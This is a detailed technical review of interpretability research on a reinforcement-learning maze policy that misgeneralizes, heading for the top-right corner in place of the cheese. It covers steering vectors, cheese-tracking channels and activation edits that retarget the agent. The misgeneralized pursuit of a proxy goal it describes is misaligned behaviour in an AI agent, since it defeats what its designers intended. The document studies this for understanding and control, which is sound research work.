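A smaller repair would do nearly as well. Keep the original discounting agent, but let the value of the cheese shrink by a constant fraction for each square between it and the corner. Say the cheese is worth 10 × 0.9^C, where C is again the straight-line distance from cheese to corner. With the earlier path lengths of 10 and 14 steps, cheese at C = 3 has a discounted value of 4.36 and beats the corner's 3.90, while cheese at C = 15 has a value of 1.23 and loses. In logarithms this adds a single term:

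log-odds = constant − κP + κQ − μC

This utility function has the same form as the regression with path lengths and the distance from the cheese to the corner. Its one odd feature is that cheese is worth less in some places than in others, but it is hardly contrived to fit the choices.

A fixed value can depend on where the cheese is but not on where the mouse is when it chooses, so it can't include E, the straight-line distance from junction to cheese. So only the weakest of the distance effects at junctions counts against this kind of utility function. The choice statistics give good grounds for rejecting fixed values with a path discount, but much poorer grounds for preferring shards. Peli and Alex nearly say this in a footnote, where they accept that behaviour at decision squares alone can't distinguish an agent with shifting priorities from one with a stable but shard-like utility function.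 Distinguishing them requires vector fields, which show what the policy does from many squares of the same maze.

### The objection that some reward function always fits

A more general form of the same dispute came up in May and June 2023. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as the set of all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. It assumes that the agent learns a goal from this set. In the comments on a blog version, Turner objected that trained policies were already known to violate this assumption, and cited the maze policy.

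Another commenter replied that the maze results show only that a few factors influence the decisions. This is compatible with the policy being optimal for some reward function, including one for which it also behaves optimally on the training mazes. The network doesn't need to compute this reward, just as an object conserves momentum without containing a representation of it.

The objection is logically correct, and it applies to far more than this network, because every policy is optimal for a reward function that gives the same reward for everything. Turner granted that one can rationalise behaviour this way after the fact and shifted the argument to prediction. The goal set does not constrain rewards outside the training mazes, so it includes a reward function that matches the training reward in those mazes and elsewhere rewards only standing at the bottom left. Most reward functions in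 the set would not have led anyone to expect a mouse that heads for the top-right and sometimes for the cheese. Before seeing how the network generalised, Turner had registered the prediction that it would tend to go to the top-right 5×5 region and look for cheese more strongly once there.

Krakovna agreed that the set doesn't predict how a network generalises, and said the paper's claim was only about tendencies to seek power. Krakovna also thought that Turner's "motivations" might be training-compatible goals in a broad sense, and that shards might be subagents, each with its own utility function and active in certain contexts, but found it hard to tell without a definition. Turner accepted that shard theory needed more precision but said the predictions could be graded anyway.

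In a comment on the March post, Turner went further, arguing that the policy had not learned a training-compatible goal at all. Going to the top-right region doesn't maximise reward in training, because the mouse still has to find the cheese. This rules out the corner as the sole goal. But "go to the top-right until the cheese is near, then go to the cheese" would have earned nearly all the reward in training, and so would the repaired discounting agent with suitable numbers. Both are compatible with training and can still fail in test mazes.

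If compatibility is too easy, the natural remedy is to ask how well a utility function predicts behaviour and how simple it is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses prediction. For a given utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise, it compares the policy with models of agents that pursue that function at every level of competence, in order to measure how unlikely it is that the policy's score is an accident. If a function assigns the same value to every outcome, all policies score alike, so the score is no evidence of a goal.

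*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) treats a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning that it rewards only a few of the possible moves. It then measures how much more probable a policy is under random sparse rewards than under random rewards in general. A cheese-only reward is very sparse. The function that Peli and Alex sketched gives a reward on every turn, so it counts as complicated on this measure, although it can be stated in four short sentences. The repaired discounting agent needs rewards at only two places in each maze, and the rule for setting them fits on one line.

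The shard description has no comparable figure. In 2024, *Exploring shard-like behavior*, which tested whether cheese influences a maze-solving network only within an area around it, still listed the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question. The claim that a coalition of shards is the more compact description will remain a hunch until someone writes the coalition as an equation with a definite number of parameters.

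## The pull toward the top-right and the limited reach of the cheese

Vector fields can show where the mouse ends up when it doesn't go to the cheese, and how near the cheese must be to attract it. Statistics on decision squares show only which branch the policy favours at one point in each maze. The rule "go to the corner unless the cheese is near" is only roughly right.

### Where the mouse goes when it leaves the cheese

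In many mazes the arrows lead from the bottom left to the top-right 5×5 region, especially when no cheese is nearby. Mini and colleagues had expected this and at first dismissed other destinations as exceptions. In the maze from seed 0, the arrows converge on a dead end on the right side, far below the 5×5 region. In the mazes from seeds 89,327 and 89,109, they lead to the top centre, except near the cheese. After finding several mazes like these, the team still thought the policy had some kind of top-right goal, but no longer thought the cheese and the top-right were its only goals.

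In seed 0 the mouse stops at a dead end, which it would not do if the policy located the top-right square of the maze and walked there. A tendency to move up and right doesn't fully explain the policy's behavior either. In a maze without loops, the only route to the corner may run down or left for a stretch, and a mouse that always took the most upward or rightward opening would get stuck in dead ends. The policy can usually get through such stretches, as its success in training shows.

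Still, a preference for certain movements may be part of the explanation. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the goal misgeneralization paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) discuss a network trained with the cheese fixed in the corner. They suggest that training favoured going to the corner over going to the cheese because the actions needed to reach the corner are simple. They did not test this hypothesis in the maze.

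### Path probabilities

To compare squares across many mazes, Mini and colleagues reduced the policy's tendency to reach a square to one number, the normalized path probability. Take the unique shortest path from the start to the square, multiply the probabilities that the policy gives to the t moves along it, and take the t-th root:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the action probabilities. For the starting square itself, they use the probability of staying put.

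The root in the normalized path probability corrects for path length. If the policy gives every correct move a probability of 0.9, the mouse walks a 10-step path without a wrong move 35% of the time and a 50-step path only 0.5% of the time. The normalized path probability is 0.9 for both.

The correction can also hide a low probability at a decisive turn. Suppose the policy gives 39 of a path's 40 moves a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the turn at the junction only 0.01. The mouse walks that path directly about 0.7% of the time, yet the normalized path probability is 0.88, so a high value doesn't mean that the mouse usually goes there.

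Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes and computed this number for every open square. The values are highest on and around the path from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner, and they tend to fall with distance from it. This confirms the general direction of travel across many mazes. It is weak evidence of where the mouse stops, because a mouse that halts shortly before the corner makes almost all the same moves as one that reaches it.

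### The top-right vector

Peli Grietzer noticed that the policy heads for the top-right more strongly when the highest reachable square on that side is closer to the extreme top-right of the grid. Turner turned this observation into an intervention in March 2023:

1. Take a maze and make a copy with an added corridor that leads to the extreme top-right. Leave the cheese where it is.
2. Put the mouse on the starting square in both versions, run the network on each, and record the 32,768 activations midway through.
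3. Subtract the activations for the original maze from those for the maze with the corridor. The result is the top-right vector.
4. Add this vector to the activations at the same layer whenever the network chooses a move, wherever the mouse is.

The corridor has to connect to the rest of the maze. In Turner's experience, opening an isolated square in the corner is not enough.

The formula in the main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues has the two mazes in the opposite order and the cheese missing from one of them. The appendix gives the order described here, which also fits the reported effects.

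In seed 0, adding the vector once sends the mouse to the top-right corner instead of the dead end where it used to settle. Most of the change is in the upper right quarter of the maze. Adding half the vector has minor effects, and adding five times the vector does little more than adding it once. At twenty times the vector, the policy breaks down and favours moving down or left. The vector also works in seeds 2 and 22 but has no effect in seed 1, a 3×3 maze, and its effect is generally weaker in small mazes.

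Mini and colleagues measured the vector's effect at decision squares in 100 mazes. Adding the vector raised the probability of the move toward the top-right. To their surprise, subtracting it did not lower that probability. Other multiples of the vector gave no appreciable improvement over simple addition and subtraction.

A vector from one maze often works in another. When Turner added the vector from seed 0 in seed 2, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. In seed 28, the same vector made the mouse tend to go up and then right, but it did not quite reach the corner. The strangest transfer was from seed 1, a tiny maze, to seed 60, a larger one, where the mouse navigated competently to the centre.

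### Whether the corner is a represented target

Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the policy tracks a "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that adding the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, but it doesn't. Turner had no explanation for this.

The evidence fits better with a more modest reading, in which the vector makes the network respond as if the added corridor were there. Convolutions spread information slowly. Mini and colleagues calculated that, at this layer, a change in a corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in each channel. The two mazes differ only in the corridor, so the vector is zero at every position too far away to be affected by it. Adding the vector adds the effects of an open corridor to the activations in one part of the grid. Subtracting it in a maze without the corridor removes effects that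 were never present, so this should not weaken the pull.

This reading could also explain the transfer from seed 1 to seed 60. The padding surrounds a small maze on all sides, so the top-right corner of a 3×3 maze lies near the centre of the image. If Turner's added corridor stayed close to that small maze, the vector marks a place near the centre, which is where the mouse went in the larger maze. A general signal for "top-right" would have sent it to the corner. Neither write-up proposes this explanation, but it could easily be tested in a maze that already has an open path to the extreme top-right. Subtracting the vector there should hide that path and weaken the pull.

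The top-right vector is therefore only partial evidence that the network represents a target. The vector changes where the mouse goes, and the destination seems to depend on a place in the image. But the edit may alter the network's representation of the maze's layout, and the network may then compute the destination from that layout. Neither Turner nor Mini and colleagues decoded a corner location from the activations of an unedited maze. The pull also exists in mazes without the extra corridor, so something other than the features in the vector must produce it in those mazes.

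The same architecture learned something more like a direction in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the coin lay at the far right during training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, even though the network's value estimate was highest when the agent was touching it. An agent guided by that estimate would have stayed at the wall or come back. Solving a maze takes more than moving in a fixed direction, but the result is a reason not to infer that an agent represents a location just because it usually ends up there.

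### Networks trained with other cheese regions

The n=1 network never detours to reach the cheese, and Turner found that the n=2 network rarely moves toward it. The n=14 network can head for the cheese from the other side of the maze.

Langosco and colleagues show that success rises with n by plotting average reward, which is ten times the success rate, but they don't give figures for each n in the text. A commenter on the follow-up statistics post predicted a success rate of more than 95% for n=15, compared with about 70% observed for n=5. Turner replied with the curve and called the comment a "nice prediction".

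A 15×15 region completely covers every maze up to that size, so the cheese could appear anywhere in those mazes when the n=15 network was trained. Turner still found a few videos in which this network missed the cheese, and recalled that it had gone up and to the right. In larger mazes, the cheese was always toward the top-right during training, which may be enough to preserve some of the pull.

Widening the region where the cheese appears in training doesn't always help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied the region's size in a different maze environment, where the usual corner is the top-left. A fraction of the training mazes had cheese in a c×c region at that corner, and the rest had it on the corner square. Agents given standard training earned low reward for every c when tested with cheese anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues used the wider region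 in every training maze, so the difference in results probably comes from how often the cheese lay away from the corner. Training methods that select mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward gave it more mazes with cheese away from the corner, which reduced the problem in some cases.

Frequency had a similar effect in CoinRun. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of training levels. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level less often as this share increased.

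### How near the cheese has to be

A reader who had already discussed the results with the team suggested that the n=5 network generally goes to the top-right, but goes to the cheese from anywhere within a square of radius 5 around it. Two mazes show that no fixed radius fits its behavior. In seed 59,195, the mouse heads for the corner from three squares north of the cheese, and in seed 26,307, it travels to cheese at the far bottom of the maze.

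Part of the variation depends on the cheese's distance from the top-right corner, the strongest predictor in the regressions. To answer Vivek Hebbar's question about this effect, Mini and colleagues made heatmaps from 10,000 random mazes with decision squares. The heatmaps show how often the mouse reached the cheese at each horizontal and vertical offset from the corner, both as raw data and in 5×5 bins. The mouse always reached cheese in the bin nearest the corner, the only region where cheese was placed during training. It succeeded less often when the cheese was farther from the corner, and the decline was not linear.

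The smallest bin in the heatmaps contains only 35 mazes, so a success rate near 50% there is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Cheese can be far from the corner only in large mazes, which also tend to have longer paths, so the heatmaps alone can't separate the effect of the corner from the effects of path length and maze size. The team noted that the plots are not direct evidence of causation.

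Hebbar pointed out that convolutions apply the same filters everywhere. The team answered that this would make it equally surprising that the mouse goes to the top-right at all. However, the linear layer near the end of the network has separate weights for every position in the grid, so it can give cheese near the corner more influence than cheese elsewhere, even if earlier layers respond to both in the same way.

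### The cheese in an empty room

*Exploring shard-like behavior*, the 2024 study of whether cheese has only a local influence, used a 15×15 maze with all the inner walls removed.

With no cheese in this empty room, the policy showed a clear preference for the top-right only near the other edges and corners. In the middle, its arrows had no distinct direction. When the experimenter put cheese in the top-right corner, the arrows turned clearly toward it, though not across the whole room. Cheese in any of the other corners or near the centre had a similar local effect, and arrows far from it barely changed.

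The weak pull in the middle of the room is further evidence against a simple corner goal, since nothing blocked the way to the corner. But the network had trained only on narrow corridors, and a room without walls lacks most of the cues it learned to use, so the result may not hold in ordinary mazes.

The study tested whether the cheese's effect is local because the network loses track of distant cheese. It used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether the room contained cheese, using examples that covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions. The author expected them to fail in the later layers when the mouse was far away, but they were perfect at most layers and 90% accurate at the policy head.

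The study also limited each probe to the activations most correlated with the presence of cheese:

| Layer | Activations needed to detect cheese accurately |
|---|---|
| First block, first residual output | more than 100 |
| First block, second residual output | more than 50 |
| Second block, first residual output | 1 |

The author took this as a sign that the network forms more abstract features in deeper layers. A simpler explanation is that each activation in a deeper layer covers more of the image. By the second block, cheese in the middle of the image can affect a 10×10 patch of the 16×16 grid. One central activation can respond to cheese across about 15 or 16 maze squares in each direction, which is just enough to cover this room but not a 25×25 maze.

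A further experiment measured how much the cheese changes each layer's activations. The experimenter ran the network with and without cheese, took the size of the difference, and divided it by the square root of the layer's size to make layers comparable. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved away from it along the diagonal, from (1,1) to (14,14).

In the early layers, the difference hardly depended on where the mouse was. It began to depend on the mouse's position at the first residual output of the third block, and did so most in the fully connected layer, where it was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese. The difference was considerably smaller when the mouse was about four squares away diagonally (5.7 squares in a straight line, or eight steps). This range roughly matched the area in which the arrows changed.

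The author links the fully connected layer to the value head, but the policy head also uses its output. The larger difference near the cheese could therefore reflect a higher reward estimate, a stronger preference for certain moves, or both.

The last set of probes predicted the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese. They did poorly in the early layers. At the first residual output of the second block, a probe using 10,000 activations explained 98% of the variation in distance. The probes did best overall at the first residual output of the third block, where those restricted to a single activation also improved markedly. Accuracy fell sharply at the policy head.

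These results make it unlikely that the mouse ignores distant cheese because the network fails to detect it, but they don't show that the network uses the distance the probes recovered. The author notes that showing this would require editing the distance feature and observing the mouse, and leaves that for later work. An empty room also can't separate straight-line distance from path distance, because without walls the two rise and fall together. The author counts the findings as support for the separate straight-line effect that the 2023 team reported, but the findings would be much the same if only path distance mattered.

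### Changing preferences and inconsistent goals

The switch from cheese to corner within a few squares in seed 59,195 may reflect a change of goals along the way, but an agent with fixed goals that discounts distant ones can produce the same pattern.

Put the discounting agent described earlier on the branch with the cheese, k steps from it, and let the whole path from cheese to corner be L steps long. The corner is then L − k steps away, and the agent goes to the cheese when

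γ^k · V_cheese > γ^(L−k) · V_corner

As k grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the path has a switching point unless one of the values is large enough to dominate along its whole length. The agent goes to the cheese on the near side of that point and to the corner on the far side.

Suppose γ = 0.95, V_corner = 8 and L = 40. With V_cheese = 10, the agent goes to the cheese from as far as 22 steps away, which doesn't resemble seed 59,195. Now suppose the cheese loses 10% of its value for every square between it and the corner, as in the modified discounting agent described earlier. Cheese 19 squares from the corner is then worth 1.35. From two steps away, its discounted value is 1.22 and the corner's is 1.14, so the agent goes to the cheese. From three steps away, the values are 1.16 and 1.20, so it goes to the corner. The path length is invented, but the example shows that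 a very short reach doesn't require a change of goals.

The local effect in the empty room is equally ambiguous. An agent with fixed, discounted goals would also have an area around the cheese where it chooses the cheese over the top-right corner. The edge of that area would be sharp or blurred depending on how randomly the agent chooses. The study interprets the area as contextual activation, in line with shard theory, but its experiments don't distinguish the two accounts.

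A mouse that turns back would be better evidence of inconsistency. Under path discounting, every step toward a target makes that target more attractive relative to the other, so an agent that has set off for the corner never turns back, apart from random moves. An agent that responds to straight-line distance might. Suppose that the corridor to the corner runs past the cheese, with only a wall between them. Each step toward that spot lengthens the path back to the cheese but shortens the straight-line distance to it. If the arrows pointed toward the corner at the junction, but pointed back toward the junction once the mouse was beside the wall, the policy's priorities would have changed along the way, which path discounting can't explain.

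In seed 0, the mouse stops in a dead end, at neither the cheese nor the corner. This case doesn't qualify because the arrows there all converge on one square, as they would for an agent with a fixed attraction to that square. Neither the post by Peli and Alex nor the paper by Mini and colleagues reports how many mazes have arrows that turn back.

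## Channels in the middle of the network that mark the cheese

Editing the network's activations can show whether it has an internal variable for the position of the cheese, which the mouse's choices alone can't show. In 2023, Mini and colleagues edited activations at the layer midway through the network where they also applied the top-right vector. This layer has 128 channels, each 16×16, while the maze grid is 25×25. Each position in a channel covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction, so no activation corresponds to exactly one square.

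### Eleven channels picked by eye

Peli Grietzer found channel 55 by looking through the channels that change when the cheese disappears from the image. Its values are positive where the cheese is, at around 0.6, and negative elsewhere, usually around −0.2. Moving the cheese left moves the positive patch left too. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the policy became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, with no other visible change in its behaviour.

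Grietzer and Turner then looked through all 128 channels and picked out eleven whose positive values visibly follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They used no numerical criterion, so they may have missed channels that follow the cheese less visibly.

Such channels are unsurprising because a convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so any channel whose filters respond to the cheese's appearance will have a patch of activation that moves with the cheese. Probes can recover a goal's rough location even from a language model that navigates a grid. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the estimates were less than two steps off on 15×15 grids.

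A goal read from a network's activations may only reflect information already in the input. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* examines a small network that plays Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's likely goals well from its activations, but just as well from the raw observation. Steering the agent toward other goals with the probes' directions failed. The important evidence for the maze policy is therefore how the mouse moves when someone changes the eleven channels.

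### Resampling from other mazes

Mini and colleagues hypothesized that the eleven channels affect the policy only by passing on where the cheese is in the image. If so, their values should be interchangeable between any two mazes that have cheese in the same place. The test, called resampling, has three steps:

1. Generate a second maze at random, with the cheese either in the same place in the image or somewhere else.
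2. Run the network on the second maze and store the values of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the original maze, but overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values and leave the other 117 alone.

Mini and colleagues tested the effect of replacing these channels' activations with those from a second maze. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the second maze was elsewhere, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The first figure would not be expected to reach 100%, because the new cheese position may lie down the same branch as the old one, or the policy may have been heading for the corner anyway. The 11% means that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's position, or that mixing activations from two mazes disturbs the network a little.

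A second measurement gave weaker support. For the first 30 mazes, the team put the mouse on each open square and averaged the change in action probabilities. As a control, they did the same with eleven randomly chosen channels from outside the group.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

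If the cheese-tracking channels depended only on the position of the cheese, the 0.88% change should be close to zero. It is 70% of the change with randomly placed cheese, and it is larger than either control figure. Turner thought these results were somewhat weaker than the hypothesis predicted. The team suspected that the channels they had picked strongly influence the policy in general, so disturbing them has a larger effect. A comparison of two single channels fits this explanation. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with cheese in the same place and 0.31% with cheese elsewhere. Resampling channel 52, which was picked at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

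The average also hides large changes at the few squares that decide the mouse's route. Suppose a maze has 150 open squares, and resampling shifts the probabilities by 90 percentage points at one junction and nowhere else. The mouse now takes the other branch, but the average change is only 0.6 percentage points. A commenter on the March post by Mini and colleagues proposed weighting each square by how often the mouse would be there, which would reduce this problem. The measurement at decision squares avoids most of it, so the gap between 40% and 11% is better evidence than the average.

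Whether the cheese was in the same place made no clear difference for the random control channels, which suggests that much of the information about its position passes through the eleven channels.

### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

Turner guessed that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. In the edit, the experimenter picks a square in the maze, sets channel 55 to +5.5 at the nearest position in the 16×16 grid, and runs the rest of the forward pass. This changes only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The mouse often goes to the chosen area and ignores the real cheese. The team had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on the maze from seed 0.

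The negative values in the channel seem to contribute little. The team set every value in the channel to −0.2 except for one high value at the target, and the mouse went to the target about as reliably as before. The main difference was that the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, whose positive patch the edit had erased.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes, targeted each open square in turn, and computed its normalized path probability. In 13×13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they set channel 55 to +5.5 and 0.695 when they set all eleven channels to +1.0. If a square 10 steps away had these values, the mouse's chance of walking straight there would be 1.3% and 2.6%, respectively. These chances are low because the averages include many squares that the mouse seldom reaches under any edit.

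Editing seven of the channels at +2.3 each did better than editing channel 55 alone, but worse than editing all eleven at +1.0. A small change in more channels therefore works better than a large change in a few.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. They may be right, but some of the shortfall could come from the crudeness of the edits. Real cheese produces a patch with a particular shape in each channel, while the experimenters wrote a single number at a single position. This explanation is more plausible because the randomly chosen channels showed so little sensitivity to where the cheese was.

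Retargeting gets harder as the target moves away from the path between the start and the top-right corner. The edit made the mouse more likely to reach the target at every distance from that path, but the probability was lower for more distant targets, both with and without the edit. When a commenter asked about the far corners of the largest mazes, a team member guessed, without measuring, that editing about eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left and 14% for the bottom-right.

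Like the artificial marker, real cheese attracts the mouse less when it is far from the top-right corner. In the resampling examples, too, the mouse usually went to the top-right when the stored activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right. The experimenters could write an equally strong marker anywhere, but the mouse still responded less when it was far from the corner, so whatever favours cheese near the corner must act at least partly after the eleven channels.

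### The cheese vector

Before anyone looked at single channels, Turner tried a broader edit that covered all 128 channels at one layer. It uses the cheese vector, which is the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze minus its activations without the cheese, both taken with the mouse on its starting square. The edit subtracts this vector from the layer's activations each time the network chooses a move, wherever the mouse is.

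In 100 mazes, this lowered the median probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving toward the top-right rose substantially, and the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. Cheese-seeking noticeably increased in only one maze, by 0.005. A random vector with entries of similar size made the policy incoherent, so not every disturbance of the layer has this effect.

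When the mouse is on its starting square, the result is trivial, because subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese from the activations with cheese leaves exactly the activations without it. The team pointed out that this no longer always holds once the mouse moves. But convolutions are local, so if the cheese is far from both the starting square and the mouse's current square, no activation at this layer responds to both mouse and cheese, and the subtraction still removes exactly what the cheese contributed. The subtraction is approximate only when the mouse is near the cheese or started near it.

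The team first thought the vector might encode a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding it should then have made the policy seek cheese more, but it had almost no effect. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the image. Adding it would then only strengthen the signal for cheese that the network had already detected. A ceiling effect may also explain part of the null result, since in half the mazes the probability of going to the cheese was already at least 0.81.

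Under Grietzer's hypothesis, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in the same place, and the team found this pattern. The vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position. It had no effect in seed 3. In general, vectors transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which is little more than one position in the 16×16 grid.

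Another prediction is that subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the two changes gave practically the same vector field in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. They regard hiding the cheese as a good approximation of what the vector does, but not a complete account.

A commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues expected the same subtraction to work at earlier layers, because at the input it would erase the cheese from the picture. The commenter suggested that if it stopped working at some later layer, the network must have started planning its moves by then. This would be easy to test, but the subtraction could also fail without any planning. It should stop working wherever the network combines the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and even a simple rule such as "go left if the cheese is to the left" has to combine them.

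### The problem with +5.5

The value that retargets the mouse is about nine times what channel 55 reaches on real cheese. An edit that far out of range could move the mouse through connections that play no part in its normal behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in general. For many conclusions, unnatural activations are harmless if what is unnatural about them does not affect the later layers. But they can switch on a hidden pathway that happens to produce the behaviour the experimenter expected.

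Resampling can have this problem too. Each stored value comes from a real maze, but the combination of values may never occur in one. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the circle, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which lies outside it, about 1.41r from the centre.

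The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether its result is misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. Two common measures of distance from natural activations were at best slightly better than chance at picking out those interventions, and often worse. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units going outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, however, about 30% of one method's successes on one task did.

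Liu and Chen also propose a test that would suit the maze policy. The experimenter repeats the edit while keeping every later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and checks how much of the effect remains. If the mouse still went to the target, which Mini and colleagues mark with a red dot, a hidden pathway that takes individual units outside their natural range would be an unlikely explanation. Liu and Chen found the test less reliable for pathways in which each unit stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural.

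Experiments other than the +5.5 edit also support the case for the cheese-tracking channels. Setting all eleven channels to +1.0 works better than that edit, and +1.0 is less than twice the natural value in channel 55. Resampling uses values from real mazes, and subtracting the cheese vector mostly restores the activations the network would have without cheese. A pathway that only very large values can activate would not explain these results. The safest conclusion is that the channels steer the mouse in normal operation, but the single-activation edit may exaggerate how much channel 55 contributes by itself.

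### A marker is not a route

These channels largely meet the definition of a represented target. An experimenter can read the cheese's position from them, and overwriting that position often sends the mouse somewhere else. A single number at a distant position in the grid can change which way the mouse turns at a junction. This counts against a purely reflexive account, in which the policy responds only to the walls around the mouse and otherwise tends to go up and right.

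A marker at the destination doesn't specify a route to it. The mouse still follows the corridors after an edit, so later layers must combine the marker with information about the walls. The resampling and retargeting experiments don't show how they do this. In March 2023 the team wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels. Channels that signal a direction may be part of the explanation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes one such channel.

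In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found an example of a stored route in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Eight of the network's channels mostly mark where the targets are, with some marking boxes or the agent. These are the closest counterpart to the cheese-tracking channels. But the network also has 59 "path channels", most of which represent moves in a particular direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that the network will later push a box, or move, to the right from there. Together, the path channels represent a route across the board before the agent takes it.

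The network builds these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can form. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored values in the 59 path channels, the share of puzzles solved fell by about 58%, compared with about 11% when they wiped the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the move as intended in 88% of cases.

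The eleven cheese-tracking channels show nothing like such a path. Their positive values are at the cheese and don't extend along the corridor that leads to it. Other channels might still contain a route, since the team chose these eleven because they mark the cheese. The Sokoban network is also better equipped for planning, because it keeps a memory between moves and runs its layers three times before each move.

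An agent may behave fairly simply even if experimenters can change its target. In the Craftax study, transplanting 500 to 50,000 of about 5 million weights from a retrained copy made the original agent pursue a different goal, such as hunting cows. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* interprets this as evidence of goal-dependent reflexes that can be partly retargeted, with no sign of long-horizon reasoning. The cheese-tracking channels would fit equally well in a maze policy built on such reflexes and in one that searches for a route.

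### Motivation or belief

Mini and colleagues presented channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why they didn't regard it as the network's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change an agent's belief about the cheese's location but not its desire for cheese, and channel 55 changes when the cheese moves, as a belief would.

Grietzer replied that the channels do more than encode a position. Each seems to respond to slightly different conditions by starting a computation that favours going to the cheese. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to the output, and found that later layers use channels 42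 and 55 differently. Mini and colleagues call such separately adjustable parts "subshards".

Turner answered that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole part of the network that attracts the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. A motivation must eventually consist of parts that are not themselves motivations, and one of those parts may well just mark where the cheese is. On this view, changing the marked position changes the motivation.

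The commenter accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts but thought the distinction between beliefs and values mattered for control. If an agent is intelligent and makes complicated plans, editing its values might predictably change what kind of thing it does, but editing its beliefs would not. Turner agreed that belief edits would not give reliable control over such agents, and said that the project was mainly about how learned motivations are structured.

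The experiments with the cheese vector favour the commenter's description. The vector works at only one place, subtracting it resembles hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the mouse seek cheese more. The different effects of channels 42 and 55 are better evidence for Grietzer's view, but they would also arise if later layers gave more weight to cheese in some parts of the maze.

This network may be too simple to show whether the edited variable is a belief or a desire. People usually tell the two apart by noting that a belief can serve several purposes. Someone who knows where the cheese is can use that knowledge to fetch it, avoid it or tell somebody else. The maze policy learned only to reach cheese, so its training never separated its record of where the cheese is from its tendency to go there. A network trained to approach cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others would allow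 a real test. If one edit moved both the place it approached and the place it avoided, calling the edited variable a belief would be much more informative.

### A network with several targets

A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town looked for similar channels in a network that pursues several targets in turn. It used Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks and reach a gem. The network had five convolutional layers instead of fifteen.

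The author recorded activations along one route through a T-shaped maze with each of four objects at its end. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but their average level depended on the object. The levels for different objects rose and fell together along the route, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of these layers. The first layer has channels that detect particular objects (five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem), but the network combines their signals in the next layer. After that, it seems to encode its target in how strongly shared channels respond, whereas the maze policy still has channels that follow the cheese in the middle of the network.

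Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed the agent's target, as might be expected if activation strength encodes the target. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 throughout one layer made it take the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52% of the time. The author found it hard to predict which number would lead to which object.

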